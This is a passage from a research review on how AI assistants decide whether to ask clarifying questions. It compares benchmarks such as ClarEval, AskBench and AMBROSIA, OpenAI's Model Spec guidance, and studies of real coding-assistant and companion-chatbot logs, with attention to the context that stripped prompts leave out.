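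The ratings are evidence that a person could have written these requests, but not that an assistant would find them unclear in use, because the experts judged the wording without any context. People often leave out details because they expect the context to supply them. "Make it match the other one" would probably be rated as natural, yet it needed no clarifying question in the earlier example with the Cancel and Save buttons.

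StackOverflow is also an odd standard for judging requests to a coding assistant. People there write for strangers who can't see their files, so an unclear post needs a follow-up question. To find out whether a request to an assistant would be unclear in use, raters would have to see it with the open file, the tests and the conversation, then count the ways it could still be read.

ClarEval gives the tested model a system prompt telling it to analyse the request carefully, ask clarifying questions if anything is ambiguous or missing, and not guess. All 2,250 items are ambiguous, so a model that always asks is never wrong to do so, and can lose marks only for asking about the wrong things or taking too long. GPT-5 Coder's first replies covered 87% of the key points, and in longer conversations it recovered 95% of the missing constraints.

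ClarEval contains only unclear requests, so it can't test whether models can tell them from clear ones. Its high first-reply scores therefore don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the field has largely solved ambiguity detection for standard tasks. The scores do show that models can work out what is missing when told to look for it. Deployed assistants run under their own developers' instructions about asking, which may encourage questions less.

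In a separate test, GPT-4o solved 89% of the clarified tasks on the first attempt but only 9% of the ambiguous ones, which confirms that the deleted details matter when the model has no other source of information.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) automates this kind of deletion for any set of questions with known answers. Its benchmark, AskBench, has 800 items from mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. In half of them, a language model removes or blurs details that determine the answer and lists what it removed. In the other half, it adds confident false claims for the tested model to correct.

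In one example, a 65-year-old man with a history of diabetes and hypertension has acute chest pain, and the question is what his ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, most likely indicates. The degraded version of the question is "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" The tested model should find out the patient's age and medical history, whether the pain came on suddenly, and the details of the ECG.

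A hospital assistant could read most of the missing details in the patient's record, but AskBench conversations start with an empty history, so the tested model has to ask for them. A question counts as unnecessary only if the model asks it after learning every missing detail, so the first question never counts as unnecessary.

Zhao and colleagues also train models on items like these. At each turn meant for gathering information, a model gains up to 1 point for asking about missing details and loses 2 points for answering. Like other training on stripped prompts, this gives the model no reason to check a record before asking.

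*InfoQuest* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an assistant can uncover details that were never in the user's request. It takes three fictional people from a collection of personas and generates an opening message that the first or second could have sent, but not the third. The sender also gets a goal, an obstacle and five constraints, such as a limited equipment budget. A simulated user has all of this information but reveals at most one fact per message, and a judge model checks the conversation against five yes/no questions about what the assistant has uncovered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, averaging 4.39 out of 5 in about eight turns. Much of that length comes from the one-fact limit, since even a perfect model would need around five turns.

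InfoQuest gives the persona to the simulated user and the judge, but not to the tested model. The persona resembles what an assistant's memory might contain after a few weeks with the same user. The released data include the personas, so researchers could put each one in the tested model's memory and see which of the five facts the model still had to ask about.

### Underspecified queries to deep research agents

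Deep research agents search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations, so a misunderstanding can waste a lot of work. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) based their deletions on real behavior. For two weeks, three junior researchers put questions from their own work to the agent DR Tulu and revised any question whose answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information that the first lacked. The missing information concerned scope (such as a period or population) in 45% of the 176 cases, technical terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%, with some overlap.

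GPT-5.4 mini then removed these kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks, and two of the researchers checked the results. Wen and colleagues gave both versions of each query to three agents and scored every report against the needs stated in the complete query.

Removing all three kinds of information at once lowered average scores by 26–65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. DR Tulu's score on one benchmark fell from 0.79 to 0.29. Removing scope or terminology lowered scores more than removing preferences. Citation accuracy did not change significantly, so the reports were as well supported as before but often answered a different question. For example, one query asked about using a nebulized drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its score halved.

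The agents rarely asked what the user meant. On the vaguest queries, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch asked in at most 2% of runs, and GPT-5.4 with search tools asked in 13–18%. More often, the agents stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing a problem. Reports with a stated assumption usually lost more quality than reports without one, perhaps because agents state assumptions when a query is especially unclear. Wen and colleagues recommend training agents to distinguish uncertainty they could resolve by searching more from information only the user can supply.

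These results show that an agent with only the query and the web does worse when details are missing, but not how often a user's other context would supply those details. DR Tulu could not hold a conversation or remember earlier queries, so the three researchers had to submit each revision as a new, self-contained query. An assistant with access to their papers and notes might have inferred some of what they added. In other cases, they may have learned the right term or narrowed their interest only after reading the first report, in which case neither context nor a clarifying question could have supplied the information at the start.

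The table compares the nine designs.

| Benchmark | Source of prompts | Who labelled them, and from what | Available context | Can asking be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qulac | Search topics from 2009–2012 | TREC, from the topic and its facets | None | Hardly ever |
| ClariQ | Qulac's topics plus clear ones | Dataset builders, from the topic | No user context | Yes, if the topic is clear by itself |
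| AmbigQA | Google queries from before 2018 | Annotators, from the possible answers | None about the user | No asking in the task |
| SituatedQA | Questions that depend on time or place | No "ambiguous" label | Date or place | No asking in the task |
| CLAMBER | Seven existing datasets | Dataset rules, GPT-4 and linguists, from the query | None beyond the query | Yes, if the wording is clear |
| ClarEval | Programming problems | GPT-4o by deletion; engineers checked without a codebase | System prompt that says to ask | No, though slow questioning costs marks |
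| AskBench | Exam and reasoning questions | A language model, by deletion from the full question | None | Only once every detail is known |
| InfoQuest | Generated messages that fit two personas | A language model, by design | None; the persona stays hidden | No, though it uses up turns |
| Deep research queries | Three research benchmarks | GPT-5.4 mini by deletion; two researchers checked | Web search | Not scored |

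Only SituatedQA pairs an incomplete question with the context that completes it, and its task doesn't allow clarifying questions. Therefore, none of the nine benchmarks can measure whether a model asks for information that was in its context from the start.

### Checking the label against context

The label can depend on context as well as wording. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) is a benchmark for systems that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It defines a question as ambiguous if, given the structure and contents of a particular database, the question corresponds to at least two SQL queries that return different results. This is a working version of $\mathcal{A}(q, c)$, with the database as the context $c$.

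Their example is "What activities does each gym offer?", which could be a request for a separate list for each gym or for the activities that all the gyms share. The gyms in the accompanying database share a yoga class, so both readings have an answer. If they had no class in common, the second reading would return nothing, and an assistant that looked at the data would have good reason to prefer the first.

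Saparina and Lapata found that most databases in academic benchmarks of this kind don't support ambiguous questions, so they generated 846 new databases. They used a language model to propose concepts and relations that would make each database ambiguous, and kept only 47% of the proposals. For questions like the one about gyms, annotators saw the database as they wrote, and an automatic check confirmed that the two SQL queries returned different results. The resulting questions show that requests can stay ambiguous in context, but producing them reliably took a lot of work. The best model at the time found 31% of the correct SQL queries for ambiguous questions and 66% for unambiguous ones.

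AMBROSIA has limits as a model for clarification benchmarks. Its only context is the database, so a user's previous queries can't resolve an ambiguity. The tested system produces SQL for every reading and never asks a question. The unambiguous questions are reworded versions of the ambiguous ones, so a system might tell them apart by wording alone. A stricter test would keep the question about gyms word for word and change only the database.

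CLEAR, a 2026 dataset, had the same issue with conversations. It required separating by hand the turns that were truly ambiguous from those that the rest of the conversation clarified. Someone who saw only the final message in each case could not have told them apart.

### The case for stripped prompts

One good reason to leave context out is that it makes failures easier to explain. Li and colleagues call ClarEval a unit test, meaning it tests one component in isolation. If an agent fails to ask a necessary question in a large codebase, it may have misunderstood the request, searched badly or lost track of a long prompt. When the prompt is a single sentence, there are fewer possible explanations. Li and colleagues also argue that an agent that can't clarify the sorting order of a list can't be trusted to clarify decisions about a whole repository.

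Short prompts also make results easier to reproduce. ClarEval's scripted user always gives the same reply to the same question. In a sample of 200 turns, its decisions about whether a question had asked for the missing information matched a language model judge's 96.5% of the time. Live context is harder to reproduce because files move, memories accumulate and developers revise system prompts.

Privacy is also a serious obstacle. The context that would clarify a real request may include someone's email, medical history or employer's code. Wen and colleagues needed consent even to use three people's conversation logs, which contained only research questions.

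Leaving out context also makes models easier to compare. Products differ in memory and file access, so a score from one product reflects the product as well as the model. Anyone can send the same bare request to eleven models, as Li and colleagues did. Bare prompts are also realistic for some uses, such as the first message from a new user who has attached nothing.

Most of these are arguments for keeping context fixed, which a benchmark can do without leaving it out. It could include an invented file, three earlier turns and a short memory, and send the same context to every model. AMBROSIA's databases and InfoQuest's personas are already invented context that researchers can publish without exposing anyone's private information. However, someone has to write invented context and check that it settles the request, and it may be tidier than a real workspace.

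The argument from control is harder to answer, because any added context creates new ways to fail. Running each item both with and without its context would help to tell these failures apart. If a model asks the right question about the bare sentence but still asks it when the answer is in an open file, it can recognise missing information but isn't using the context it has. Li and colleagues' argument about trust applies only to models that fail the one-line test, which will probably do no better in a repository. A model that passes may still ask its users for things they have already told it.

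## What deployed assistants are told about asking

ClarEval's system prompt instructs every model to ask when something is unclear. Developers of real products also give their assistants instructions about asking questions, and some of these instructions discourage it. A benchmark without a system prompt therefore omits instructions on when to ask, as well as facts about the user.

### OpenAI's rule on clarifying questions

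The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, which amounts to comparing $(1-p)L$ with $c$. The assistant should first try to fill any gap from context, file searches or the web, "resorting to direct user queries only when uncertainty persists". A model that followed this rule would behave like the checker in the earlier table. In its system prompt for the Claude apps, Anthropic similarly prefers searching to asking, at least for facts that a search can supply, as in the example about last night's match.

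The rule also allows responses between asking and guessing. The assistant can answer and state its assumption, or start on the work while it waits for a reply. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, the assistant should usually make an attempt and mention what information would improve the result. OpenAI prefers a stated assumption to a trivial question because the user can correct the assumption.

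OpenAI illustrates the rule with examples, including these:

| Request | What else the assistant has | Response OpenAI wants |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's card for a husband | Nothing | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Nothing | List those in Rochester, New York, and offer to cover a different Rochester |
| The Giants' roster | Nothing | Ask which team, or cover them all |
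| The Giants' roster | A memory that the user supports the San Francisco Giants | Give San Francisco's roster |
| Translate Python code into JavaScript | A developer's instruction to output only code | Translate it without asking |

The request about the Giants is the same in both rows, but the right response depends on the assistant's memory. OpenAI counts giving San Francisco's roster as a violation if the assistant had no reason to choose that team.

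For the Rochester request, OpenAI counts "Do you mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota?" as a violation. A benchmark that labels requests by how many readings they have would probably reward that question. It isn't obvious why OpenAI treats the Giants request differently, since a wrong roster is about as easy to correct as a wrong list of colleges. Perhaps OpenAI thinks that most people who mention Rochester mean the one in New York, while "the Giants" has no one obvious meaning. Two careful annotators could easily disagree about cases like these.

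OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, adding guidance on context, memory and personalization and adjusting some default behaviors, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The current rule on questions may therefore differ from the 2025 one.

### What a developer can change

The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Instructions from OpenAI, developers and users come next. Guidelines rank lowest, and contextual cues alone can override them. The rule on clarifying questions is a guideline, so a developer can change how often the assistant asks without mentioning questions. In the translation example, the instruction to output only valid JavaScript rules out a question. OpenAI's model answer still includes a code comment stating its assumption that the program runs in Node.js.

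Under the root-level rules on damaging actions, an assistant should lean towards checking first if the user seems to have made a mistake or an instruction comes from a doubtful source. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added two related principles for agents in September 2025: an agent must stay within a scope that it and the user both understand, and it must minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones. Under these rules, a developer who writes "never ask questions" can stop an assistant from asking about formatting, but that instruction alone doesn't authorize the assistant to delete a user's email.

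Users and developers can give permission in advance, however. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants an assistant to book a whole business trip to London. The assistant checks once, listing assumptions such as non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, and offers to make all the bookings if they are right. In another example, a user who has turned on a setting that applies code changes automatically requests a fix for a memory leak, and the assistant edits the code without asking. A stripped prompt would contain the request but not the setting that makes editing without asking acceptable.

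OpenAI also warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could teach people to approve everything automatically. Needless questions may therefore make a user's later answers to important ones less reliable. The simple rule doesn't account for this effect because it treats each question separately.

### Advice on writing system prompts

OpenAI also publishes prompting guides for developers. The blog gu-log (2026) reproduces a template for GPT-5.5 that favours progress when a request is clear enough to attempt. The template limits questions to cases where the missing information "would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk". For coding agents, OpenAI advises developers to specify when GPT-5.5 should continue and when it should ask for help.

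In its guide to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as more likely to ask when the user's input could materially change the result, and warns that it may stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. The technology site kocpc, in its summary of the guide, gives GPT-5.6 Sol as the comparison and recommends telling Astra what it may assume and what it must confirm, rather than banning questions outright.

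The summary includes sample wording for more autonomous work. It instructs the model to infer the user's intent and the scope of the task from the instructions and earlier conversation, and to lean towards acting. A prompt stripped of context has no earlier conversation to infer from, so only the push towards acting has any effect. Adding a realistic system prompt to a benchmark without restoring the rest of the context could therefore encourage the model to make silent assumptions that it would not need to make in real use.

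### The same request under two system prompts

An instruction can change the right response to the earlier "normalize" request without making it clearer what the user means. Suppose again that min-max scaling and z-scores are equally likely, and that a wrong choice wastes 10 minutes.

In the first case, the system prompt is "You are a statistics tutor. Help students make their own choices." A student uploads a column of numbers and types "normalize this". The tutor should ask which scaling suits the exercise. Asking takes about a minute, and even a correct guess would deprive the student of practice in choosing, which is part of what they need to learn.

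In the second case, the system prompt reads: "You process files overnight. Nobody reads your messages until 8 a.m. Return only the finished file." The same request arrives at midnight. A question would delay the file by eight hours, so $c$ is 480 minutes. A guess wastes 5 minutes on average, so the assistant should go ahead without asking. At $p = 0.5$, asking would be better only if a wrong guess wasted more than 16 hours.

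OpenAI advises agents that remain uncertain to make assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios. Here, instead of guessing, the assistant could keep the original column and add both scaled versions, with clear names. If the job required an irreversible step, such as overwriting the only copy of the data, it would be safer to leave that file alone and flag it for the morning.

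Neither system prompt indicates which scaling the user prefers, so $p$ is 0.5 in both cases. The difference comes mostly from $c$, which depends on whether anyone is there to answer. Adding "use z-scores unless the file says otherwise" to either prompt would change $p$ instead. A benchmark needs to specify both $p$ and $c$, because a model may be right not to ask even when it knows exactly what is missing.

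Tutors also ask questions to teach. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set up an algebra tutor to give hints rather than solutions. The student has to find the dimensions of a garden with an area of 40 square metres whose length is 3 metres more than its width. When the student demands the full solution, the tutor suggests turning the description into an equation and asks, "Any idea how to do this?" The tutor already has all the information needed to solve the problem, but a benchmark that only checks whether the first response contains a question would count this as a clarifying question.

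An assistant often has to work out from the prompt whether anyone can reply. A 2024 draft of OpenAI's Spec, available in retranslated form as *LLM Specification*, had a setting for interactive use and tied clarifying questions to it. The 2025 version lists no such setting, and OpenAI points out that an assistant reached through the API can't know whether there is an end user separate from the developer. Likewise, when a benchmark request is sent through the API without added instructions, the model has to guess whether a person or a program will receive its answer.

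### Intended policy and actual behavior

These documents are good evidence of what OpenAI wants and what it advises developers to write, but much weaker evidence of how often its models ask clarifying questions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior, but also describes it as partly a target and doesn't claim that the models already meet it perfectly. The description of Astra is closer to evidence about behavior because it reports a tendency that OpenAI observed, though a measured question rate would be more informative.

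*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their developers' published rules. It split each developer's rules into separate statements and used GPT-4.1 to write prompts testing them, keeping 20 per statement. For OpenAI's Spec, this produced 920 prompts covering 46 statements. A language model then judged whether each response complied. When the judge was a model from the same developer, Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

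These percentages don't estimate how often users would see a violation, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad responses. The models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also now old. The judges were sometimes too literal, marking several models down for explaining how to perform CPR because OpenAI's wording called for disclaimers and generic advice. Still, the gaps are large enough that a published rule about asking shouldn't replace measuring whether models follow it.

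Neither SpecEval nor ClarEval can show how much an instruction about asking questions matters, because neither varies it. An experiment could test this by changing only that passage of the system prompt and keeping the model, requests, files and history fixed. One version might encourage questions, another might discourage them, and a third might not mention them.

The experiment would have to count questions about requests that the context settles separately from questions about requests that it leaves unclear, because the overall question rate combines them. In the earlier set of 100 requests, the context settles 60. If encouraging questions raised their number from 20 to 40, the model might have started asking about all 40 unclear requests, or it might have added 20 questions whose answers were already in its files. The experiment would also have to record whether the model opened the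 relevant files, since discouraging questions might make it search harder or guess more.

### Is the default worth measuring?

A defender of stripped prompts could reply that they measure a model's default behavior, which every developer starts from. Some developers will write a system prompt that never mentions questions, and their users will get the default behavior. OpenAI gives a similar reason for having defaults. It says that working out the right behavior from general principles each time would be impractical and make models less predictable, so the Spec provides guidelines that developers can keep or replace.

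This is a good reason to run some tests without an instruction about asking, but a weaker reason to leave out the rest of the context. OpenAI's default includes looking at the context before asking, which a test without that context can't measure.

The default also doesn't always favour asking a question, as the Rochester example shows. A benchmark that claims to measure the default should credit a reasonable answer that states its assumption. It should also name the model and the date, because OpenAI says Astra has a different tendency from its predecessor, and the company revised the Spec twice between August and October 2026.

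A tester can measure an assistant's default behavior in context by supplying the open files, earlier turns and memory but leaving the instruction about asking out of the system prompt. Memory needs some care, because a saved preference such as "stop asking me so many questions" is also an instruction about asking.

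## What records of real use show

The figure in the earlier example, where context settled 60 of 100 unclear requests, was invented. A real figure would have to come from records of what people type and what their assistants can see at the time. Researchers have begun to publish such records for coding assistants and companion chatbots. These records don't give the percentage, but they show how much people leave out of their messages and where some of the missing information can be found.

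### Messages that depend on the session

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 74,998 messages that developers sent to the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot in 11,579 sessions between September 2024 and March 2026. The developers used a tool that saves chats as files in the project, and they published those files on GitHub with their code, so none of them was writing for a study.

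Thirty-four percent of the messages were 50 characters or shorter. Some, such as "Nope, still gray." and "sans tiret" (French for "no hyphen"), mean almost nothing on their own, but anyone who had followed the session would know what was still grey. Another 9% were longer than 1,000 characters, often because the developer had pasted in an error log and left the assistant to find the relevant part.

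Developers asked for something new in only 6% of messages. In another 25% they adjusted existing or in-progress code, and in 7% they redirected the assistant when its code ran but wasn't what they wanted. Tang, Xu and colleagues call this *progressive specification*, because developers work out what they want over many turns instead of stating it at the start.

The share of short messages doesn't show how many messages depend on context, because a short command can be complete in itself and a long message can refer to an earlier turn. The clearest cases are terse orders such as "fix it" that rely entirely on the session, and they make up about 1.5% of messages. Many corrections also depend on the session, so the total share of context-dependent messages must be higher, but the published categories don't isolate it.

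Tang, Xu and colleagues criticise HumanEval, one of the sources of ClarEval's problems, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can resolve real issues from open-source projects. Both assume that the task description is complete and self-contained. They warn that a model tuned on such tasks may score well but cope badly with ambiguity, lose track of a changing goal, or fail to point out missing constraints. Deleting details from a self-contained task, as ClarEval does, makes the request incomplete, but it answers only part of this criticism because there is still no session in which to find the missing details.

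The logs also contain problems that a clarifying question would not have prevented. One developer asked, "Why aren't you following @user-preferences.mdc right now?" The assistant apparently had the preferences file but wasn't following it. Other developers changed their minds partway through, so they could not have answered an earlier question about their new requirements.

### First requests compared with benchmark problems

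Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, measured what developers leave out of their first request. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions that developers agreed to have recorded. From 5,851 sessions, they took each opening request to write new code or fix a bug, then removed text that an agent or tool had generated. This left 718 requests, which they compared with 1,229 problems from two versions of SWE-bench.

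GPT-5.4 sorted the content of each request into fields. A bug report can describe the problem, the desired behavior, the steps to reproduce the bug and the software environment. A feature request can describe the feature and the motivation for it. Anything else, such as a link or a date, counts as additional information.

Problem statements, alone or with some additional information, made up 88% of the real requests but only 7% of the benchmark problems. One such request is "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by the warning message. It doesn't state whether the glossary should merge the two spellings or treat them as separate terms, though the wording hints that they should be separate.

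Real requests can be long because error messages count as part of the problem statement. They averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in the conventional benchmarks that Kim and colleagues examined. The two differed more in content than in length. Only 5% of real bug reports described the desired behavior, compared with 74% of benchmark ones.

### The same tasks with less information

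To find out whether the missing fields matter, Kim and colleagues took 381 benchmark tasks that had every field, cut them down to match real requests, and rewrote them in a more casual style. Seven models attempted both the original and the rewritten versions, with access to the full repository and up to 100 steps to search it and edit the code. The benchmark's tests checked each solution.

All seven models solved fewer tasks when given the realistic requests, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of them, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average fall was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests. Six models also took slightly more steps, which suggests that they searched a little harder but didn't fully make up for the missing details.

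Kim and colleagues then removed one field at a time, using four of the models:

| Field | Share of real requests that include it | Share of benchmark problems that include it | Average effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired behavior (bug fixes) | 5% | 74% | 8.0 points lower |
| Reproduction steps (bug fixes) | 9% | 67% | No consistent loss |
| Environment (bug fixes) | 3% | 26% | No consistent loss |
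| Additional information (bug fixes) | 27% | 48% | No consistent loss |
| Motivation (feature requests) | 9% | 96% | 3.4 points lower |

The result for desired behavior held for all four models. The result for motivation is weaker, because only DeepSeek V4 Flash had a clear loss and the other three models' losses could be noise. The casual style made no consistent difference.

These results make sense if a repository can supply the information for some fields better than for others. An agent can inspect the environment and often reproduce a bug by running the code. It may find the desired behavior in documentation or tests, but sometimes only the developer knows what should have happened. Kim and colleagues suggest that coding tools either ask about desired behavior and motivation before starting or infer them from the request and the repository.

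The score could fall by 6.4 points whether few or many requests needed a clarifying question, so the fall does not measure their share. Suppose a model solves 6 fewer tasks out of 100. It might have overlooked a file containing the answer in all 6, in which case no request needed a question. Or 30 requests might have left the desired behavior open. If the model could solve only 15 of these even with the full description, and guessed right on 9 of the 15, it would also lose 6.

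SWE-bench Pro, one of the two versions, gives each problem a list of requirements that the tests check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the problem text before dividing the text into fields. Cutting a field could therefore remove details that the tests check but that few developers would have typed, which would make the fall larger than in real use.

The agents had the repository, but they also lacked an open file, earlier sessions and any memory of the developer, and they couldn't ask questions. That context might have prevented some of the failures, while others might have been avoidable only by asking a question. The seven models didn't include the strongest available, such as GPT-5.6 or Opus 5, which might infer more from the same repository.

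The experiment does show that a repository makes up for much of what real requests omit. On average, the models lost only about 14% of their original success rate. GPT-4o lost about 90% in ClarEval, where it had no repository to consult. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since ClarEval keeps only tasks that can't be solved without assumptions. Still, a benchmark that deletes the same kinds of detail and supplies no files would probably exaggerate how often a coding agent is stuck.

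### How often older conversation matters

An assistant's memory could settle many unclear requests if people often refer to things they said long ago. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied ten people's conversations with a companion chatbot, which lasted 36 to 120 days and contained 27,218 messages in total.

Language models identified what each message referred to in a random sample of 1,169 messages that the users had sent, and a further step checked any proposed reference to older material against the record. About 86% referred to something in the current thread, usually two messages back and never more than 15. Another 10% referred to nothing earlier. Only 3.4% needed anything from outside the thread, such as an old exchange or a fact about the user. The figure drops to 1.3% after excluding messages whose subject was already visible in the recent conversation.

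A test that removes the whole conversation therefore takes away something most of these messages refer to, while one that omits only the history from before the current thread affects few of them. This is a point in favour of simpler benchmarks, since a few earlier turns are much easier to supply than months of history.

However, the 3.4% is a share of all messages, including small talk. The share could be much higher among unclear requests, since people may leave out a detail because they have already mentioned it. Three of the ten users had no messages that needed older conversation, and the need was concentrated in the longest relationships. Someone who has used the same work assistant for a year might refer back more or less often than any of these users.

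When a message did need older material, the material was usually far away. Behnam and colleagues searched the rest of the users' messages for more such cases, bringing the total to 404, and calculated how far back an assistant would have to read to find everything each one needed:

| Turns available before the message | Share of the 404 messages fully covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 31% |
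| 5,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

The last 128,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) covered 45% of the messages, and the last million covered all of them. The two heaviest users supplied 336 of the 404 messages, so the curve mostly describes very long relationships. Even so, a benchmark that adds ten earlier turns doesn't test long-term memory.

An assistant that can't hold the whole history has to search it and decide when searching is worthwhile, and both were difficult here. A standard keyword search put a needed message among its top five results only about a quarter of the time. In the random sample, 40 messages needed older material. A model that saw each message and the three before it flagged 6 of them, and wrongly flagged 40 others.

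Searching every time can also bring in irrelevant results that crowd out more useful context. The earlier calculation about looking before asking counted only the time a search takes. In an experiment that scored how closely a model's replies matched reference replies, the average was 1.43 out of 2 when the model was given ten messages from a keyword search, the same as with no context. With the three most recent messages, the average was 1.62.

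### What a gain from added context measures

Behnam and colleagues also explain why an average improvement from added context can be misleading. Let $m$ be the share of messages that need older conversation, $g_1$ the average gain on those messages, and $g_0$ the average gain on the rest. The overall gain is

$$\Delta = m\,g_1 + (1-m)\,g_0$$

The experiment replaced the three preceding messages with the messages that the reference reply was supposed to draw on, and the score in the random sample rose by 0.108. Only 3.4% of the sample needed older conversation ($m = 0.034$). The score rose by $g_1 = 0.125$ for those messages and by $g_0 = 0.107$ for the rest. Messages that needed older conversation therefore contributed about 0.004 of the overall gain, and the rest contributed about 0.104, or 96%.

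Those messages improved because the supplied context also included recent turns that the reference reply had used. The heading above the context differed between the two conditions, which may explain part of the gain. In a separate comparison, presenting the same ten search results as retrieved memories instead of earlier turns made the model 10 to 14 points more likely to bring up the past, even when nothing from the past was needed.

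Supplying older conversation still raised the score by 0.455 on the 167 messages whose reference replies used it. This large benefit is hard to see in the overall average because the group is small.

A model's overall question rate hides the same kind of mixture, so a drop in questions after adding context isn't necessarily an improvement.

A benchmark also needs both items that require the older conversation and items that don't. If every item requires it, $m$ is 1 and the second term is zero, so the gain can't include improvements on messages that didn't need the older conversation. But then a model that always searches its memory is never wrong to search, just as a model that always asks is never wrong to ask in ClarEval.

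### Having the details and using them

*RealCompanion* judged replies against a reference, while *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) had users rate their own conversations. For four months, 40 paid participants talked to Luke, a diary companion built on GPT-4.1-mini. Each of the 1,872 sessions used one of seven memory setups, chosen at random. The simplest gave Luke a summary of past conversations. The other six added either earlier turns, in one case all of them, or a search over them.

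Users' satisfaction was practically the same with all of these setups, despite large differences in accuracy on existing memory benchmarks. After removing 11 participants, mostly for giving nearly identical ratings every time, Sumida and colleagues found that no setup's average satisfaction differed from the summary's by more than 0.06 standard deviations. On the benchmarks' direct questions about past conversations, accuracy ranged from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with every earlier turn.

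Every setup included the summary, so this is evidence about adding more memory to a summary, not about having no memory. The extra detail also had few chances to matter. The researchers found 147 moments when a user or Luke explicitly brought up an earlier session, which amounts to 1.4% of the users' turns. This figure is a minimum because they searched only for explicit signals, such as "As I mentioned before". Still, better recall probably couldn't have changed the average rating much if it was relevant to so few turns.

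Luke also often failed to use details it had. One user planned to relax by listening to the music Luke had recommended. With every earlier turn in its prompt, the model replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind and named none of the musicians. When asked directly, it listed Bruno Mars and four Japanese artists. The model was tested with the full history on 72 moments in which users referred to an earlier conversation. It answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant facts, but only 7.9% of those facts appeared in its ordinary replies.

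The 7.9% understates Luke's performance, since a good reply needn't name every musician. On a less strict measure, whether the reply showed any memory of the topic, Luke scored 22%. GPT-5.5 scored 53% on that measure with only the summary, so newer models do better, but more history didn't consistently improve its score either.

A model that can recall a fact when asked may still fail to notice when that fact makes a clarifying question unnecessary. A clarification benchmark therefore has to test both whether the model can recall the missing detail and how it handles the unclear request.

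In the 48 sessions that contained such moments and had usable ratings, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation higher when Luke's reply showed memory of the topic. The data come from only 16 users, and the researchers did not randomize which replies showed memory, so something else about those sessions could explain the difference.

The satisfaction results can't show whether context would spare users unnecessary questions. Sumida and colleagues did not measure clarifying questions, and a rating covers a whole session, so one needless question might barely affect it. A diary companion also has less need to ask than an assistant that edits files or books flights, because a wrong guess usually does its user less harm.

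### What logs leave out

*Programming by Chat* classified developers' messages to an assistant without asking the developers what they had meant. GPT-5 mini labelled the purpose of each message using its text, the developer's previous message and the assistant's latest reply. Its labels agreed fairly well with human ones, but the human labels were also inferred from text. If a developer rejects an assistant's work, the log may not show whether the assistant misread the request, the developer worded it badly, or the developer's goal changed.

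The logs also lack some of the context that the assistant had. The tool that saved the developers' chats doesn't consistently record images, references to selected code, or whether the developer accepted an edit. The message "Nope, still gray." may have come with a screenshot. Researchers who used such a log to decide which requests were unclear would risk repeating the mistake of labelling a request without its context.

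Samples of first requests, such as the 718 in Kim and colleagues' comparison, leave out most of what people type. In the sessions that Tang, Xu and colleagues studied, only about 15% of messages opened a session. These opening messages were on average twice as long as later ones and four times as likely to ask for something new. Fewer than 1% of them corrected the assistant's direction, compared with 8% of later messages. First requests are therefore probably more self-contained than later messages, so the finding that 88% of first requests contained little beyond a problem statement may understate how much developers leave unsaid over a whole session. However, the two collections cover somewhat different tools, so the pattern may not hold in both.

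Even an opening request can depend on earlier work. Developers often started a new chat to continue the same task, and some had the assistant write a progress file or a prompt for the next chat. Kim and colleagues also removed opening requests that consisted only of a link to an issue or a saved command. This was reasonable for a study of how people describe tasks, but it excluded the requests that rely most on outside context.

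The people in these records are unusual too. Two-thirds of the repositories in *Programming by Chat* had a single contributor, so the logs contain relatively little work by teams, where coding standards and colleagues' decisions might clarify more requests. The companion studies cover ten users of one app and 40 paid diarists, 37 of them women.

A log also records each request only once, with the context it had. If an assistant acted on "fix it" without asking for clarification, the log can't show whether it would have asked if the editor had been empty.

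## Experiments that give the same request with and without context

An experiment, unlike a log, lets researchers send a model the same request with and without the context that might clarify it. Xu and colleagues, who supplied the "normalize" example, did this for coding requests with their benchmark CAPA. It tests whether an assistant that has read a user's earlier sessions can tell what that user means in a new one.

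### Earlier sessions from the same user

CAPA contains 600 sessions from 60 simulated users. Each user has one of ten personalities, such as a junior developer on a tight deadline or a wary security auditor. Like ClarEval, CAPA starts from complete programming problems and uses a language model to remove or blur details. The difference is that each CAPA user is unclear in the same two ways every time, out of a possible six:

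| Habit | Example |
|---|---|
| Using terms from the user's own field | "Sample sequence" for a list |
| Blurring conditions | "The small ones" instead of a numerical limit |
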